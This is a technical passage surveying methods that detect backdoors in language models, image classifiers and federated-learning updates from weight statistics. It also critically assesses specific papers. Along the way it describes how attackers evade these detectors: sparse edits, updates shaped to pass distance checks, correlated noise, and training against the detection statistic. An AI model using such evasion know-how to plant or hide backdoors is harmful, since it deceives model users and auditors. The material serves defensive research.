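The size of the sampling error depends on a detail that the paper leaves out. Pallakonda and colleagues do not say whether they took the 100,000 entries from the same positions in the fine-tuned tensor and the base tensor. If they drew the two samples independently, even identical tensors would show a gap by chance. For two independent samples of this size, chance alone produces a gap larger than the following value in only 5% of comparisons:

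$$1.358\sqrt{\frac{2}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.0061$$

On that assumption, the poisoned 4B model's value of 0.0067 would be weak evidence that anything had changed. It is also the largest of many values, and if the audit covered 70 tensors and none of them had changed, the largest value would typically be about 0.0073.

The benign control's values suggest that the sampled positions were the same. Independent samples from identical tensors would differ by about 0.0039 on average, but the largest value for any tensor in the 4B control was 0.0030. Two of its tensors had a value of 0.0014, and independent sampling would produce a value that small less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

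With matching positions, the sampling error is much smaller, because an entry affects the gap at a given value only if fine-tuning moved it across that value. Even if 5% of the sampled entries crossed it in one direction or the other, the standard error would be only about 0.0007. The difference between 0.0030 and 0.0067 would then be real for these two models. For the 8B models, all the values are far above 0.0061, so it hardly matters whether the positions match. In either case, a small sampling error does not show that poisoning caused the difference.

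### Why a histogram can miss a sparse edit

Fine-tuning usually changes a large share of a model's weights, but an attacker who edits the parameters directly may change very few. If a fraction $e$ of a tensor's entries changes, the KS statistic between the old and new tensors cannot exceed $e$.

To see why, let the tensor have $n$ entries, with values $\theta_i$ before the edit and $\theta'_i$ after it. The gap between the cumulative curves at any value $x$ is

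$$F(x) - G(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[\theta_i \le x] - \mathbf{1}[\theta'_i \le x]\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An unchanged entry contributes 0 to the sum, and a changed entry contributes −1, 0 or 1. There are $en$ changed entries, so the gap is at most $en/n = e$. It reaches $e$ only if all the changed entries cross the same value in the same direction.

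The limit holds however large the changes are. In the ten-weight example, moving one weight gave a KS statistic of 0.1 whether it moved to 0.1 or to 2. The JS divergence in bits also cannot exceed $e$, and the Wasserstein distance cannot exceed $e$ times the largest single change. The KL divergence has no such limit, because a single weight in an otherwise empty bin makes it infinite, but an edit that stays within the layer's usual range of values avoids this infinite value.

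Mohammed Tanveer's *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* provides an extreme case. Tanveer altered Phi-2, a public language model, so that a trigger made it produce a short marker text. The altered model differs from the original in 6,092 of 2,779,683,840 weights, or about 0.0002%, so the KS statistic between their whole-model histograms is at most 0.0000022. No single weight changed by more than 0.094, so the Wasserstein distance is at most about 0.0000002.

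Examining tensors separately helps only a little. All the changes are in the embedding tensor, which turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, and the output projection tensor, which turns the model's final activations into a score for each token. Tanveer does not report their sizes, but Phi-2 has a vocabulary of 51,200 tokens and represents each with 2,560 numbers, so each tensor has about 131 million weights. Even if all 6,092 changes were in one tensor, its KS statistic could not exceed 0.00005. A random sample of 100,000 of that tensor's weights, as in the Qwen audit, would include fewer than five changed ones on average.

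The behavioural evidence for this backdoor is weaker than in the Qwen experiments. Tanveer confirmed that the trigger produced the exact marker text but did not measure the ASR over many prompts. This doesn't affect the limit on the KS statistic, which depends only on the number of changed entries.

### Separate histograms for each class

An evaluator without the original model can recover some of the lost information by splitting a layer into meaningful parts. In an image classifier, the final layer has one row of weights per class. The model computes a class's score by multiplying each activation by the corresponding weight in that row and adding the results. In many networks these activations are never negative, so a positive weight can only raise the score.

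*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh et al., 2021) found that in backdoored networks, the row of weights for the attacker's target class often has a clearly different distribution from the rows for the other classes. The method compares rows within the same model, so it requires neither a benign model nor any data.

Reese and colleagues describe a simple test based on this finding. The evaluator adds up the weights in each row and applies Dixon's Q test, which looks for a single outlier in a small sample. The test divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the full range of values. Suppose a street-sign classifier has five classes with row sums of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 4.0. Then

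$$Q = \frac{4.0 - 1.5}{4.0 - 1.0} \approx 0.83$$

For five values, anything above 0.71 is significant at the 5% level, so the evaluator would suspect the last class.

A change confined to one row could easily go unnoticed in a histogram of the whole layer. In a classifier with 50 classes, each row contains 2% of the final layer's weights, so even if the backdoor changed every weight in one row, the layer's KS statistic could not exceed 0.02.

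The row test has a narrow scope, however. Reese and colleagues describe it for universal backdoors, in which the trigger sends any input to the target class. The network then has to raise the target's score whatever else the image contains, which encourages large positive weights. A backdoor that affects only stop signs needs such weights less. The test also covers only the final layer. A benign class could have an unusual row sum for other reasons, such as being much more common in the training data.

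### Subtracting the original weights

If the evaluator has the original model, subtraction preserves the position of every weight. Tanveer subtracts each tensor of the original from the corresponding tensor of the suspect and calculates the length of each row of differences. The row's z-score says how many standard deviations this length lies above the average for the tensor:

$$z_r = \frac{\lVert \Delta_r \rVert - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

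Tanveer flags any row with a z-score above 3. In the altered Phi-2, three rows exceeded this threshold, and the highest score was 226.27. The edit was therefore easy to see after subtraction, even though it could change a tensor's KS statistic by no more than 0.00005.

The z-score of 226.27 is a poor measure of how large the edit was. If only one row of a tensor with $N$ rows has changed, its z-score is $\sqrt{N-1}$, because the length of the change appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. For Phi-2's 51,200 rows, this gives $\sqrt{51{,}199} \approx 226.27$, the reported value. The score is high because the other rows are unchanged, and a change a thousandth as large would have given the same score.

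Benign fine-tuning can produce high z-scores too. Tanveer compared three modified versions of another public model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The maximum z-score was 20.43 for a version with a directly edited backdoor, 14.64 for a version with a backdoor from poisoned data, and 14.08 for a benign fine-tuned version. All three were far above the threshold of 3. That threshold would be too low for large tensors even if the row lengths followed a bell curve, because about 70 of 51,200 rows would exceed it by chance.

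Tanveer tested only one benign version, which was trained on about half as many examples as the poisoned one, so even the small difference between their scores may be unrelated to the backdoor.

Tanveer also built a scanner that can work without the original model. It looks for tokens that might be triggers, checks for unusual activations and inspects the model's outputs for suspicious actions, such as requests to start a program. It then classifies the model as clean, suspicious or backdoored. On 22 models, it gave these verdicts:

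| | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

If a repository rejected only models with the verdict "backdoored", the detection rate would be 80% and the false positive rate 0%. If it also rejected those with the verdict "suspicious", it would reject all 22 models. The 80% and 0% figures are uncertain. The test included only 17 clean models, so the actual false positive rate could be as high as 16% at 95% confidence. Tanveer also adjusted the scanner's rules using some of the same models, and several of the backdoored models were variants of one another.

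These verdicts illustrate how hard it is to clear a benign model without a baseline for what is normal. In an earlier trial with five clean models, rare and special tokens were enough to make most of them look suspicious. The verdicts do not test the subtraction method, because the scanner worked without reference weights on this set of models.

### Using clean fine-tuned models as a baseline

Subtracting the base model's weights removes features that the suspect model inherited from it. *Watch the Weights* (2025) measured how much this matters. Its method extracts the main directions from a matrix of weight differences, then flags prompts whose activations align unusually well with one of them. On five backdoored language models from earlier research, it detected every backdoor perfectly. When it used the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model, detection remained perfect for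 only two of the five. For one of the others, it flagged 6.7% of the backdoor prompts and mistakenly flagged 9.7% of the ordinary prompts.

The weight differences still include the changes made by benign fine-tuning. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses several clean fine-tuned models to separate these changes from the backdoor's. The method subtracts a trusted reference from the suspect model and scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight differences act on it. The idea is that a backdoored model must become unusually responsive to the tokens in its trigger.

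These scores were nearly useless on their own. The token rankings for two unrelated clean models with the same base had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the score reflected the base model and not the fine-tuning. Khilar therefore measured how many standard deviations each token's score was from the same token's scores in a few clean fine-tuned models. With this change, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models.

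The overall size of the weight differences also caused false alarms. A suspect trained with a different recipe from the clean models could have larger differences throughout, which made a benign model look abnormal. The method flagged two of six clean models until Khilar rescaled every model's differences to the typical size for clean ones. It then flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor. The same correction might help with Pallakonda and colleagues' audit, where longer training and poisoning can both increase the KS value.

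The method is less reliable against an attacker who knows about it. When Khilar trained backdoored models to keep this statistic low, the method failed to identify the trigger in either design tested, while the ASR remained at 100% and accuracy on ordinary prompts did not change. The weights still contained a trace of the trigger. In all eight models trained this way, a trigger token ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, but another token scored higher elsewhere and displaced it from the overall result.

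## Measuring the distance between whole weight vectors

Tanveer and Khilar both subtract a reference model from the suspect, then search the differences for unusual rows or tokens. An evaluator can instead treat all the differences as one long vector and measure its length and direction. The evaluator then doesn't have to guess where a backdoor might be, but reducing millions of numbers to one or two can easily hide a backdoor's effect on the weights.

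### Length, direction and distance

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights at the start of training and $\theta_i$ the weights after client $i$ has trained on its own data. The client's update is $\delta_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$. The update norm $\lVert\delta_i\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For two updates, the Euclidean distance and the cosine similarity are

$$d(\delta_a, \delta_b) = \lVert\delta_a - \delta_b\rVert \qquad\qquad \cos(\delta_a, \delta_b) = \frac{\delta_a \cdot \delta_b}{\lVert\delta_a\rVert\,\lVert\delta_b\rVert}$$

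The starting weights cancel in the subtraction, so the distance between two updates is also the distance between the two models. Cosine similarity, however, changes when the starting weights are included. Suppose two updates are perpendicular to each other and to the starting weights, and each is 1% as long as the starting weights. The cosine similarity is then 0 between the updates and 0.9999 between the complete models. A paper that reports a cosine similarity therefore needs to state which vectors it compares.

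A small addition to an update barely affects either measure. Take a benign update of length 1 and add a perpendicular component of length 0.1. The new norm is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$, an increase of 0.5%, and the cosine similarity with the original update is $1/1.005 \approx 0.995$. Both numbers would be the same whether the extra component was harmless noise or made the model respond to a trigger.

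Measuring each layer separately can make the same component much easier to see. Suppose it lies entirely in one layer, where the benign update also has a length of 0.1. Within that layer, the norm rises by 41% and the cosine similarity falls to 0.71. But more comparisons produce more false alarms. If each of 50 layers has an independent 1% chance of looking unusual in a benign update, about 39% of benign updates will have at least one unusual layer.

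### Why federated learning is the main setting

Federated learning largely avoids the problem of permutation symmetry, because all the clients in a round start from the same weights. The server also has many updates to compare, often 10 to 100 per round.

The clients' data still differ, and researchers usually simulate this by giving each client an uneven mix of classes, so that one has many stop signs and another almost none. The more uneven the mix, the farther apart the benign updates lie, and the harder it is to pick out a malicious update by its distance from them. Distances measured with evenly split data may therefore be a poor guide to those in a real fleet of cars.

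### An early comparison of malicious and benign updates

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) compared updates by distance and by histogram in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. Ten clients, one of them malicious, trained a small image classifier on pictures of clothing. The malicious client tried to make the combined model label one specific picture of a sandal as a sneaker. The attack has no trigger, so it is not strictly a backdoor, but the server faces the same problem of spotting one bad update among good ones. The clients' data all came from the same distribution, which should have made the malicious update easier to spot.

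Their distance test looks at a range of values. The server measures the distance from the suspect update to every other update and records the smallest, $l_s$, and the largest, $u_s$. It also records the smallest and largest distances among the other updates, $l$ and $u$. It flags the suspect if

$$\max\{|u_s - l|,\ |l_s - u|\}$$

reaches a chosen threshold. If benign updates lie between 4 and 6 apart, a suspect with distances from 8 to 9 scores 5. A suspect with distances from 1 to 2 also scores 5, so the test catches updates that are suspiciously close to the others as well as those that are too far away. A suspect whose range exactly matches the benign one scores 2, the width of that range, so the threshold has to be higher than this.

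The malicious client's updates were easy to recognise when it did not try to hide them. Their histogram was narrower than a benign update's and had more entries near zero. Their distances from the benign updates fell from round to round, while the distances among benign updates stayed roughly constant. A model with the malicious update applied was also much less accurate on ordinary pictures.

Bhagoji and colleagues then tested updates designed to pass these checks. In one version, the histogram resembled a benign one and the range of distances was close to normal, but the update passed the accuracy check in only 10 of 15 rounds. In another, the distances overlapped the benign range throughout training and the accuracy was close to the combined model's. The combined model still mislabelled the sandal with high confidence.

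They also tested Krum, a defence that relies on distance alone. Krum adds up each update's distances to its nearest neighbours and uses only the update with the lowest total. It chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds, whereas a random choice among ten clients would have picked it about four times. Benign updates scatter because the clients' training differs, so an update designed to lie near the middle can have a lower total than any of them.

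### Counting how many malicious updates a server catches

Plots of distances do not show how often a server would make the right decision. For this, *BackFed* uses three measures:

- Precision is the share of flagged updates that are malicious.
- Recall is the detection rate for malicious updates.
- The false positive rate has its usual meaning, but the benchmark measures it only in rounds without any malicious clients.

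The benchmark calculates precision and recall only in rounds with at least one malicious client. Suppose ten cars send updates, two of which are malicious, and the server flags three updates, one of which is malicious. The precision is 1/3 and the recall is 1/2. False positives do harm even without an attack, because the server may keep discarding updates from the only cars that drive in snow.

The benchmark's main experiments on small colour photographs used 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and drew 10 at random for each round. In rounds with at least one malicious client, about 15% of the updates would be malicious on average, so flagging updates at random would give a precision of about 15%. FLAME, which groups updates by cosine similarity, had a precision of 4.1% and a recall of 11.5% against a fixed trigger pattern. If these figures pool all the rounds, FLAME flagged nearly half of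 the benign updates but only about one in nine malicious ones. It raised the ASR to 84.2%, from 58.2% when the server simply averaged all the updates.

High recall can be just as misleading. A detector called BackdoorIndicator had 100% recall against a trigger split among several clients, but its precision was 13.7%, about what it would have been if the detector had flagged everything.

Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates, did much better. Its precision and recall were both 83.0% against the fixed pattern, and the ASR fell to 12.2%. However, the researchers gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, and it flagged exactly that many. This makes precision and recall equal, and both are probably higher than a real server could achieve without knowing that number.

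Catching most malicious updates may not stop an attack. When the attacker optimised the trigger to fool the model, Multi-Krum had a precision and recall of 81.8%, but the ASR was still 100%. The trigger had an ASR of up to 60% before the attacker began to poison the model, so some of this success did not depend on malicious updates. Comparing updates cannot detect a weakness that benign training has produced.

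### Why one distance is not enough

In a large model, a small backdoor component barely changes the distance between weight vectors, because many small, harmless differences already add up to a large distance. Suppose two benign clients' updates differ by 0.01 in each of a million weights. The distance between them is $0.01 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$. If a backdoor adds a component of length 1 to one update, perpendicular to the difference between the two, the distance rises only to $\sqrt{10^2 + 1^2} \approx 10.05$.

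Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a related problem in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*. Under certain conditions, as the number of dimensions grows, the difference between the distances to the nearest and farthest of a set of random points becomes negligible compared with the distances themselves. For example, if each coordinate is an independent draw from a standard bell curve, the vectors' lengths vary by about 7% with 100 coordinates but by about 0.07% with a million.

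Their conclusion that Euclidean distance becomes meaningless in high dimensions is too strong. If benign norms varied by only 0.07%, an increase of 0.5% would stand out. It goes unnoticed in practice because clients' data and training differ, which makes benign norms vary much more.

Huang and colleagues recommend adding the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding weights. They argue that it separates points better because the gap between the nearest and farthest points grows with the number of dimensions. But the distances grow too, and if the coordinates are independent, the gap shrinks relative to them at the same rate as it does for Euclidean distance.

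A better reason to use both distances is that together they show how widely a change is spread across the weights. A change of Euclidean length 1 has a Manhattan length of 1 if it affects a single weight, but 100 if it is spread evenly over 10,000 weights. An attacker who keeps the Euclidean length within the normal range may therefore still produce an update with an unusual Manhattan length, as the unusually sparse updates that Bhagoji and colleagues found would have.

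The defence by Huang and colleagues uses three measurements for each client: the Manhattan and Euclidean distances between the client's model and the starting model, and the cosine similarity between the two complete weight vectors. It then works as follows:

1. For each measurement, the server adds up the absolute differences between the client's value and every other client's.
2. It combines the three sums into one score, using their covariance matrix to account for their different scales and for how they usually vary together.
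3. It discards a fixed share of the clients, those with the highest scores, and averages the rest.

The covariance matters because an update can combine individually normal values in an abnormal way. Suppose benign updates have Euclidean lengths between 0.8 and 1.2 and Manhattan lengths that are always about 80 times as large, between 64 and 96. An update with a Euclidean length of 1.1 and a Manhattan length of 66 is within both ranges, but its ratio is 60 instead of 80.

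Huang and colleagues tested different combinations on the same kind of small colour photographs as *BackFed*. The table shows the ASR for three attacks. In the attack with large updates, malicious clients scaled up their updates. In the other two, they kept the Euclidean norm of their updates within a limit, and in the last they also used rare images that benign clients were unlikely to have.

| Measurements used | Large updates | Limited norm | Limited norm, rare images |
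|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 64.8% | 14.4% | 55.1% |
| Manhattan only | 0.6% | 25.6% | 64.8% |
| Euclidean only | 0.6% | 17.8% | 54.1% |
| Cosine only | 2.2% | 30.0% | 66.8% |
| Manhattan and cosine | 1.7% | 23.7% | 6.6% |
| All three | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.1% |

Any one of the three measurements was enough to stop the large updates. Against the other two attacks, using only one measurement was usually worse than no defence, presumably because the server discarded benign updates and kept malicious ones. Using all three reduced the ASR to 3.1% in the hardest case and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs only from 87.1% to 86.9%.

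How the measurements were combined mattered as much as how many there were. When the researchers divided each measurement by its maximum instead of using the covariance matrix, the ASR in the hardest case was 62.2%. For the other two attacks, this version had the same accuracy and ASR as the Manhattan distance alone, which suggests that the Manhattan distance dominated the combined score.

These results show how well the combined model resisted the attacks, not how many malicious updates the server caught. The defence also needs most clients to be benign. In a test that varied the share of malicious clients, it failed when half were malicious, as did every other defence.

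### Updates that look normal alone but not as a pair

Every measurement in that defence describes one client's model, and the server looks for unusual values. Two updates can each have normal values and still be related to each other in a way that benign updates never are.

*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) studies federated learning with a form of differential privacy in which each client limits the influence of any single training example and adds random noise to its update, so the update reveals little about any one example. The noise also hides differences between clients. Suppose two clients have identical updates of length 1 and each adds independent noise of length 10. The cosine similarity of their updates falls from 1 to about 0.01.

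In their measurements without noise, pairs of malicious updates were close together and had high cosine similarity, while pairs of one malicious and one benign update were farther apart and less similar. When every client added noise, the cosine similarities for all types of pair were close to zero and the distances overlapped. When only the benign clients added noise, the malicious updates remained closely aligned with one another, which a server could in principle detect.

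They also tested malicious updates whose noise looked normal in each update but was related between updates. With two malicious clients, the noise vectors pointed in exactly opposite directions. Each update would appear to contain an ordinary amount of bell-shaped noise when examined alone. But if noise made up most of each update, the cosine similarity between the two would be strongly negative, whereas independent noise vectors are almost perpendicular. In a model with a million weights, the cosine similarity between independent noise vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.001, so even a value of −0.1 would almost never occur by chance.

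Li and colleagues tested whether existing defences detect such pairs by measuring the retention rate, the share of updates that a defence keeps. The table gives the rates for a classifier of handwritten digits when two of the 30 clients in each round are malicious. The MESAS defence combines six statistics, including Euclidean distance and cosine similarity.

| Noise in the two malicious updates | FLAME kept: malicious / benign | MESAS kept: malicious / benign |
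|---|---|---|
| None | 2% / 57% | 6% / 98% |
| Independent | 18% / 57% | 47% / 88% |
| Opposite | 44% / 55% | 5% / 97% |

Li and colleagues attribute the low retention rates for opposite noise to the distinctive geometry of the pair. The MESAS results support this, since the defence kept 47% of the malicious updates with independent noise but only 5% of those with opposite noise. The FLAME results are evidence against it, because FLAME kept more malicious updates when the noise was opposite. A test designed to look for the pair would therefore detect it easily, but an existing defence that uses cosine similarity might not.

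The relationship between the updates also weakens as more malicious clients share it. With four malicious clients, MESAS kept 60% of the malicious updates, and FLAME kept 99% of them but only 46% of the benign ones. To claim that a group of updates is indistinguishable from benign ones, an evaluator therefore has to compare them in pairs and larger groups.

### What weight distance implies about the backdoor

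*Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a lower bound, under restrictive assumptions, on how far a backdoor must move the weights.

They describe a task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. For the street-sign classifier, the primary task consists of ordinary photographs with their correct labels. The backdoor task also includes stop signs with the yellow note and the label "speed limit". The backdoor distance between these tasks is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Calculating it doesn't require comparing weights, because it is a distance between tasks.

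The bound uses two further quantities. The first, $\alpha$, is the backdoor distance divided by the probability of an input on which the backdoor would work if someone added the trigger. If stop signs make up 2% of all photographs and the backdoor distance is 0.002, then $\alpha = 0.1$. The second, $\kappa$, is the probability of those inputs without the trigger divided by the probability of their triggered versions in ordinary data. If stop signs without a yellow note are 500 times as common as stop signs with one, then $\kappa = 500$.

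For a benign model with weights $\theta_P$ and a backdoored model with weights $\theta_b$, the lemma by Tang and colleagues is

$$\frac{\kappa\sqrt{mL}}{\lVert\phi(X)\rVert}\,\alpha \;\le\; \lVert\theta_b - \theta_P\rVert$$

where $X$ is a set of $m$ inputs, $L$ is the number of classes, and $\phi(X)$ describes how strongly the outputs on those inputs respond to small changes in the weights.

The main idea is simple. The lemma assumes that the outputs change in proportion to the weights:

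$$f_b(x) = f_P(x) + \phi(x)\cdot(\theta_b - \theta_P)$$

The total change in the outputs on $X$ then cannot exceed $\lVert\phi(X)\rVert$ times the distance between the weights. If the backdoor requires a total change of 5 and $\lVert\phi(X)\rVert$ is 100, the distance between the weights must be at least 0.05.

The linear formula is a good approximation for very wide networks whose weights move little during training. It may hold for a short fine-tuning run, but not for two models trained from different seeds. The lemma also assumes that the trigger is fixed, that both models have learned their tasks well, and that triggered inputs are no more common in the backdoor task than in ordinary data.

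The inequality sets a minimum distance that the weights must move if a backdoor changes the task substantially, but the weights can also move far when the backdoor changes the task only slightly. A large distance is therefore not evidence of a backdoor. A small distance rules out a large $\alpha$ only if the evaluator knows $\kappa$, which depends on the trigger, and the outputs are not very sensitive to the weights. If they are very sensitive, the minimum distance may be too small to be useful.

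Tang and colleagues also tested six detectors on 800 benign image classifiers and 4,800 that had been backdoored using six attacks. For each attack and dataset, they rescaled the best detector's accuracy so that guessing scored 0 and perfect detection scored 1. This score had a correlation of 0.98 with a normalised version of the backdoor distance.

That correlation is evidence about the distance between tasks rather than between weights. The researchers chose each classifier's design at random from four architectures, and Euclidean distance is undefined between weight vectors of different lengths. The experiment also violated one of the lemma's assumptions. For a *BadNets* backdoor, for example, the attacker's weighting of triggered inputs was about 40 times the value the lemma requires. The correlation may also look stronger than it is because the attacks fall into three clusters, with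 four of the six attacks having normalised distances between 0.92 and 1.

### What does a KL divergence of 0.018 compare?

A small number can also be misread when a paper doesn't clearly say what it measures. In *Unveiling Hidden Threats*, Wang, Shen and Lam (2025) report a KL divergence of 0.018 for their federated backdoor attack, 41.2% lower than the 0.0306 of an earlier attack. The abstract gives the percentage but doesn't name the two distributions. Because the attack works through model updates, a reader could easily assume the figure measures how closely the parameters resemble benign ones.

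The definitions later in the paper show that the divergence is between the distributions of triggered and clean data. A value of 0.018 therefore measures how much the trigger changes the input and gives no information about the weights.

Even as a measure of the input, the figure is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they estimated it, or whether they compared individual pixel values, whole images or features. The choice matters because a histogram of pixel values, like a weight histogram, ignores position, so it might hardly change when a small but obvious pattern appears in one corner of the image.

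The paper's theoretical limit of 0.025 isn't conclusive either. The derivation relies on Pinsker's inequality, which gives a lower limit on the KL divergence, not an upper one. Also, with the stated values, one version of the formula gives 0.00125 instead of 0.025, and the version in the proof, which includes the number of input dimensions, gives 3.84 for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image.

The paper reports one measurement of the updates, a Euclidean distance of 0.07 between the malicious and clean updates, which is below a detection threshold of 0.15. It doesn't give the usual distance between benign clients' updates or the basis for the threshold, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.07 is unusual. Wang and colleagues also report that five defences detected the attack between 8.7% and 14.9% of the time, but they give no false positive rates, so it is unclear whether those defences flagged the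 attack any more often than they flagged benign training.

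## Measuring how far the backdoor is concentrated in a few channels

Changing only a few weights barely affects a histogram or an overall distance, but it can still determine what a network does. In a convolutional layer with 512 output channels, each channel has about 0.2% of the weights, so even replacing all of one channel's weights cannot change the layer's KS statistic by more than 0.002.

The change in distance can be just as small. If each channel's weights form a vector of length 1, the layer's full weight vector has a length of about 22.6. Tripling one channel's weights moves the layer by a distance of 2, whereas two layers of this length with unrelated weights are about 32 apart. But the channel responds three times as strongly to whatever it detects. If it detects yellow notes, and later layers connect it to the "speed limit" label, the stronger response may be enough to determine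 the output.

Researchers use three measures to look for such channels: UCLC, TAC and TUP.

### UCLC: how strongly a channel can amplify its input

A backdoor lets a small change in the image cause a large change in the output. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* that some channels in a backdoored network should therefore be unusually sensitive to their input. They measure sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. If changing a photograph by a distance of 1 can change a channel's output by at most 6, the channel's Lipschitz constant is 6.

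Calculating this constant exactly is hard for a deep network, but the weights give an upper bound on it. For channel $k$ in layer $l$, the upper bound on the channel Lipschitz constant (UCLC) is

$$\mathrm{UCLC}_k^{(l)} = \lVert w_k^{(l)} \rVert \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma(W^{(i)})$$

Here $w_k^{(l)}$ contains the weights that feed the channel, and $W^{(i)}$ is the weight matrix of an earlier layer. The spectral norm $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU does not appear in the formula because it never increases the difference between two inputs.

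Suppose the first layer doubles one input and leaves a second unchanged, so its spectral norm is 2. A channel in the next layer combines the results with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, which form a vector of length 1. Its UCLC is 1 × 2 = 2. For positive inputs, the channel computes $1.2x_1 + 0.8x_2$, and its true Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{1.2^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 1.44$. The bound would be exact only if the channel put all its weight on the input that the first layer doubles. Such overestimates multiply over many layers.

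Zheng and colleagues simplify the calculation in two ways. They leave out the product over earlier layers when comparing channels within a layer, because those channels all share it. They also arrange each channel's weights in a small matrix, with a row for each input channel and a column for each position in the filter, and calculate its spectral norm. This avoids building the very large matrix that represents a convolution.

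The second simplification gives an approximation that can be too low. A 3 by 3 filter of ones multiplies a uniform grey image by 9, except at the edges, but the simplified calculation gives only 3. Tajalli and colleagues probably use the simplified version too, since they report values around 6 for an 18-layer network, where the full product would usually be much larger. Such values are useful for comparing channels or models, but they are not actual limits on amplification.

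Many image networks also have batch normalisation, which rescales each channel after the convolution. Zheng and colleagues merge this step with the convolution before they calculate UCLC. The merging matters because a channel whose convolutional weights look ordinary in a histogram can still have a high UCLC if its normalisation scale is large.

UCLC can also differ between networks that behave identically. In the four-weight network described earlier, rescaling one hidden unit leaves the function unchanged but raises that unit's UCLC from 1 to 10. Some of the variation in UCLC between benign models may therefore reflect no difference in their behavior.

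To find suspicious channels without a benign model, Zheng and colleagues select channels whose value exceeds their layer's mean by more than a chosen number of standard deviations. If the values in a layer of 512 channels followed a bell curve, a threshold of three standard deviations would select at least one channel in about half of all benign layers. These false positives are acceptable for removing suspicious channels, which is their purpose, but they make a selected channel weak evidence that the model has a backdoor.

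### TAC: how much the trigger moves a channel

An evaluator who knows the trigger can measure each channel's response to it directly. Zheng and colleagues run the same images through the model with and without the trigger and define the trigger-activated change (TAC) as the average difference in the channel's output:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \big\lVert F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(T(x)) \big\rVert$$

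$D$ is a set of clean images, $T(x)$ is image $x$ with the trigger added, and $F_k^{(l)}$ gives the channel's map of responses. The double bars denote the Euclidean length of the difference between the two maps.

Larger images tend to produce larger TAC values because the formula includes every position in the map. If the trigger changes each position by 0.5, TAC is 2 for a map of 4 by 4 positions and 4 for a map of 8 by 8. TAC values from datasets with different image sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

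Zheng and colleagues used TAC to check whether UCLC finds the right channels. They trained ResNet18, a common image classifier, on a dataset of small photographs with a BadNets backdoor, which uses a fixed patch as its trigger. In some layers, a few channels had extremely high TAC, and most of these also had abnormally high UCLC. This supports using UCLC when the trigger is unknown, but the test covered only one type of backdoor and compared channels within a model. Tajalli and colleagues found much weaker agreement when they used the two measures to rank different models.

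Xu, Koffas and colleagues calculated TAC for 512 channels in models backdoored by a range of attacks. The values were substantially higher than in benign models, and often much higher in a few channels than in the rest. This was true even of attacks designed to hide the trigger in the image or to make the activations of triggered images resemble those of ordinary images.

A high TAC shows that a channel responds to the trigger, but the backdoor might not depend on that response. Xu and colleagues tested whether it does by setting the weights of high-TAC channels to zero. For each of ten earlier attacks, they found a threshold at which the ASR was low and accuracy on ordinary images remained high. These backdoors therefore depended on channels that mattered little to the model's ordinary task. When they repeated the test on their own attack, Grond, accuracy on ordinary images fell along with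 the ASR, which suggests that its backdoor shares channels with the ordinary task.

### TUP: combining the two measures

TAC has a weakness as a measure of the backdoor, because a large trigger changes the activations of benign models too. A yellow note that covers part of a stop sign's edge will affect any channel that detects red edges. Tajalli and colleagues correct for this by dividing the TAC of each channel in the backdoored model by its TAC in a benign model trained on the same data. They then multiply this ratio by UCLC to obtain the TAC–UCLC product (TUP):

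$$R_j = \frac{\mathrm{TAC}_j^{\text{backdoored}}}{\mathrm{TAC}_j^{\text{benign}}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{TUP}_j = R_j \cdot \mathrm{UCLC}_j$$

Consider two invented channels in the street-sign classifier. Channel A detects yellow squares, and channel B detects red edges.

| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| TAC in the backdoored model | 12 | 14 |
| TAC in the benign model | 2 | 14 |
| Ratio $R$ | 6 | 1 |
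| UCLC | 4 | 6 |
| TUP | 24 | 6 |

Channel A responds to the note six times as strongly as its counterpart in the benign model, and its TUP is four times that of channel B. Channel B has the higher TAC and UCLC, so either measure alone would rank it above channel A. But the note affects channel B just as much in the benign model, so the backdoor doesn't cause its response.

The ratio assumes that channel $j$ has the same role in both models. Because of permutation symmetry, it need not: channel 12 might detect red edges in one model and sky in another. Tajalli and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with new seeds, and trained the benign reference models with those seeds too. Sharing a seed makes the channels more likely to match but doesn't guarantee it. The ratio can also become very large when the benign channel hardly responds. A rise from 0.01 to 0.1 gives the same ratio as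 a rise from 1 to 10.

Tajalli and colleagues interpret a high TUP as a sign that a channel both responds to the trigger and strongly influences the model's output. The second part is doubtful because UCLC depends only on weights between the image and the channel. It measures how strongly the channel can respond, not how much later layers use that response. A channel whose outgoing weights are all zero can have a high UCLC, and even a high TUP, without affecting the label.

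All three measures require access to the inside of the model, but they differ in what else the evaluator needs to calculate them:

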